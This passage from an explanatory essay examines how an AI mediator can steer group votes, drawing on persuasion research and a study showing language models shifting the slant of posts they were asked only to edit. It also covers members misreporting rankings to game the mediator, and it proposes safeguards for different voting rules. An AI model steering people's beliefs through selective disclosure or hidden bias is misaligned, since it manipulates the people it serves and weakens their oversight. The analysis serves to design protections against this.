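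Quandt also regrets that the accords gave other Arab leaders roles in future talks without consulting them. A unanimity rule does not protect people who have no vote, such as these leaders.

### Choosing what the voters learn

A mediator can influence beliefs without saying anything false. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, study a sender, such as a politician, who wants a proposal to pass and controls what voters can learn about it. Their main model makes these assumptions:

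- The group chooses between one proposal and the status quo, and the proposal needs *k* of *n* votes.
- Voters start with the same beliefs, have no private information and update their beliefs correctly.
- The sender wants the proposal to pass whatever the truth is, and knows no more than the voters do.
- The sender chooses a test in advance, and everyone knows how it works and sees its result.

In an example adapted from one of theirs, Ida, Jon and Kim share a roof with one weak section, which is equally likely to be above any of them. A repair would leave the person under that section 1.1 better off and each of the others 1 worse off. Without further information, each neighbor expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. If an inspection located the weak section, two of them would still vote no.

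The mediator instead orders an inspection that names one of the two sound sections, chosen at random. If it names Kim's, Ida and Jon each have an even chance of living under the weak one. Each expects to gain 0.05 from the repair, so both vote yes. Whichever section the inspection names, two neighbors vote yes, so the repair always passes and each neighbor loses 0.3 on average. This happens even though the inspection is accurate and everyone knows what the mediator wants. Under unanimity the repair would fail, because the neighbor whose section was named would vote no.

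Alonso and Câmara prove that under unanimity, the sender's test leaves no voter worse off on average than having no test. Under any lower threshold of *k* votes, at most *k* − 1 voters gain, and the rest do the same or worse. Under majority rule, the voters who don't gain are always a majority.

A stricter rule can also force the mediator to provide better information. Suppose three members are considering a patch that has a 30 percent chance of working. Each gains 1 if it works, but if it fails they lose 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The mediator chooses a test that passes every patch that works and as many that fail as possible without losing the votes needed for approval.

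Under majority rule, the mediator needs the vote of the member who would lose 2 from a bad patch. That member will accept a test that lets a bad patch through up to 15 percent of the time overall, because at that rate the expected loss (0.15 × 2) equals the expected gain of 0.30. Under unanimity, the mediator also needs the vote of the member who would lose 3, so the limit falls to 10 percent.

| Loss if the patch fails | Average result under majority rule | Average result under unanimity |
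|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 0 |

Alonso and Câmara prove that no voter prefers a lower threshold to unanimity if all voters rank the possible situations in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the truth. If voters share only the ranking, and a majority would reject the proposal without a test, a majority still finds any supermajority rule at least as good as simple majority.

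The cooperative does not meet the stronger condition. E would oppose the full levy even if everyone knew the roof was about to fail, so under unanimity E could block a repair the other members have good reason to want.

### Private messages to each member

Alonso and Câmara's sender gives everyone the same message, but an AI mediator can send each member a different one. Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, study such private messages. In their model, a project may be good for some voters and bad for others. The voters have the same chance of benefiting but differ in how much they would lose, and all of them would reject the project before receiving any message. The sender commits to a method for choosing messages before knowing whom the project would benefit. Voters know the method, but each sees only their own message.

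Under unanimity, it makes no difference whether the messages are private or public. If the sender can base each message on how the project would affect everyone, the sender gives the most demanding voters just enough information to make them indifferent between voting yes and no. More lenient voters may gain.

Under any rule short of unanimity, the same sender can make approval practically certain, even though every voter would have rejected the project without its messages. It usually advises more people to vote yes than the rule requires, so no single vote decides the result. Occasionally it advises exactly the required number, mostly when the project is good for those people. A voter who considers only the cases where their own vote decides the result therefore has reason to follow the advice.

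Approval is no longer certain if the sender can base each voter's message only on how the project affects that voter. Under rules that require less than unanimity, this restriction makes all the voters better off than when the sender can use information about everyone.

These results describe the most an ideal sender could achieve, and real members can compare their messages. But an AI mediator resembles the model's sender in that its instructions can settle how it will behave before it talks to anyone. Under majority rule, a mediator that interviews members separately should publish any facts or advice about the proposal that it gives one of them, but not what members told it in confidence.

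A mediator can also shift beliefs without anyone planning it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The edits still tended to shift the posts, for example in favor of gun control and against atheism. The shift often matched the opinion a model gave when asked directly, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41), and on atheism the two were opposed. Asking a mediator for its opinion on levies is therefore a poor test of how it will reword E's objection.

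### Members who steer the mediator

Members can also mislead the mediator. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the example of an expert panel that averages its members' estimates. A member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the average by reporting a higher number than they believe. Many other aggregation methods have the same problem, and the paper describes an impossibility result for methods that try to prevent such manipulation while keeping the group's judgments rational.

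Under unanimity, members have a reason to exaggerate their objections. Q, the levy with a hardship exemption, has a net gain of 21 across the five members. If the gains and losses were money that the mediator could move between members, it could leave all five better off than under the status quo. But if each member claims to need at least 5 to agree, the claims add up to 25 and the mediator will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

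Under majority rule, a member can instead misreport a ranking. If the mediator chooses drafts by Borda count, Q beats P by 10 points to 9 when everyone ranks honestly. A, who prefers P, can rank the options P, S, R, Q, as though the exemption were worse than leaving the roof alone. This cuts Q to 8 points and makes P the winner. E can respond by falsely ranking Q first, which brings Q back to 10. Neither lie would change the result under the Schulze method, because P beats every other option by three votes to two whatever D and E report, and A, B and C have no reason to lie when their favorite is already winning.

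*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers members' preferences instead of asking for them. A member can therefore also influence which drafts the group sees by writing a more extreme opinion. If members delegate their rankings to AI agents, the agents might look for false rankings that help their members. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) proposes a way to test this, using elections small enough for a program to check every possible ballot.

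Misreporting opinions doesn't always change the consensus. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people who can misreport their opinions but incur a penalty for doing so. In equilibrium, nobody reports a view closer to the consensus than the one they hold. The exaggerations cancel out if the most influential people hold typical opinions, but distort the consensus if those people's opinions are unusual. A mediator should therefore worry most about a member whose views are far from the others' and who is especially good at influencing its drafts.

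### Which safeguards suit which rule

Letting members propose their own text is probably the best protection under majority rule, because the mediator is then no longer the only one drafting. In the garage example, an owner's proposal to spend $40,000 would easily defeat the mediator's $80,000 draft. *Habermolt* already lets members' AI agents add a candidate statement when they think an important position is missing. Under unanimity, a member's proposal can't override anyone's veto, but it may reveal a deal the mediator missed, like the plans the threatened agents requested in Ali's bargaining games.

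Showing the drafts that the mediator rejected also works best under majority rule, provided that members can still vote on them. The owners could then see that the mediator had written a $40,000 version and held it back. Under unanimity, showing these drafts might make agreement harder, since each member could hold out for their favorite. The mediator could reduce this risk by showing only the drafts it expects everyone to accept and explaining how it chose among them.

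Disclosing the mediator's objective helps under both rules, but it doesn't prevent steering under majority rule. Ida, Jon and Kim knew that the mediator's objective was to get the roof repaired, and two of them still voted yes. Under unanimity, anyone who distrusts the objective can refuse to agree until they have better information. The disclosure should include the mediator's full instructions, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a bias in how the AI model Grok explained posts about abortion came from a single guideline from the social network X. One drawback of disclosure is that if members know the mediator's objective is to please whoever is least satisfied, they all have a reason to sound dissatisfied.

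The members' final approval is the main safeguard under unanimity. It is much weaker under majority rule, where two members approved every step toward Kim's 90 units. A majority-rule group should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance and compare the last draft with both the previous draft and the original status quo. So should a group that seeks consensus first but falls back on a majority vote.

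Under unanimity, members should see one another's commitments in writing before they give their final answer. If the mediator tells E that A, B and C have agreed to a larger exemption, E should be able to read what they agreed to.
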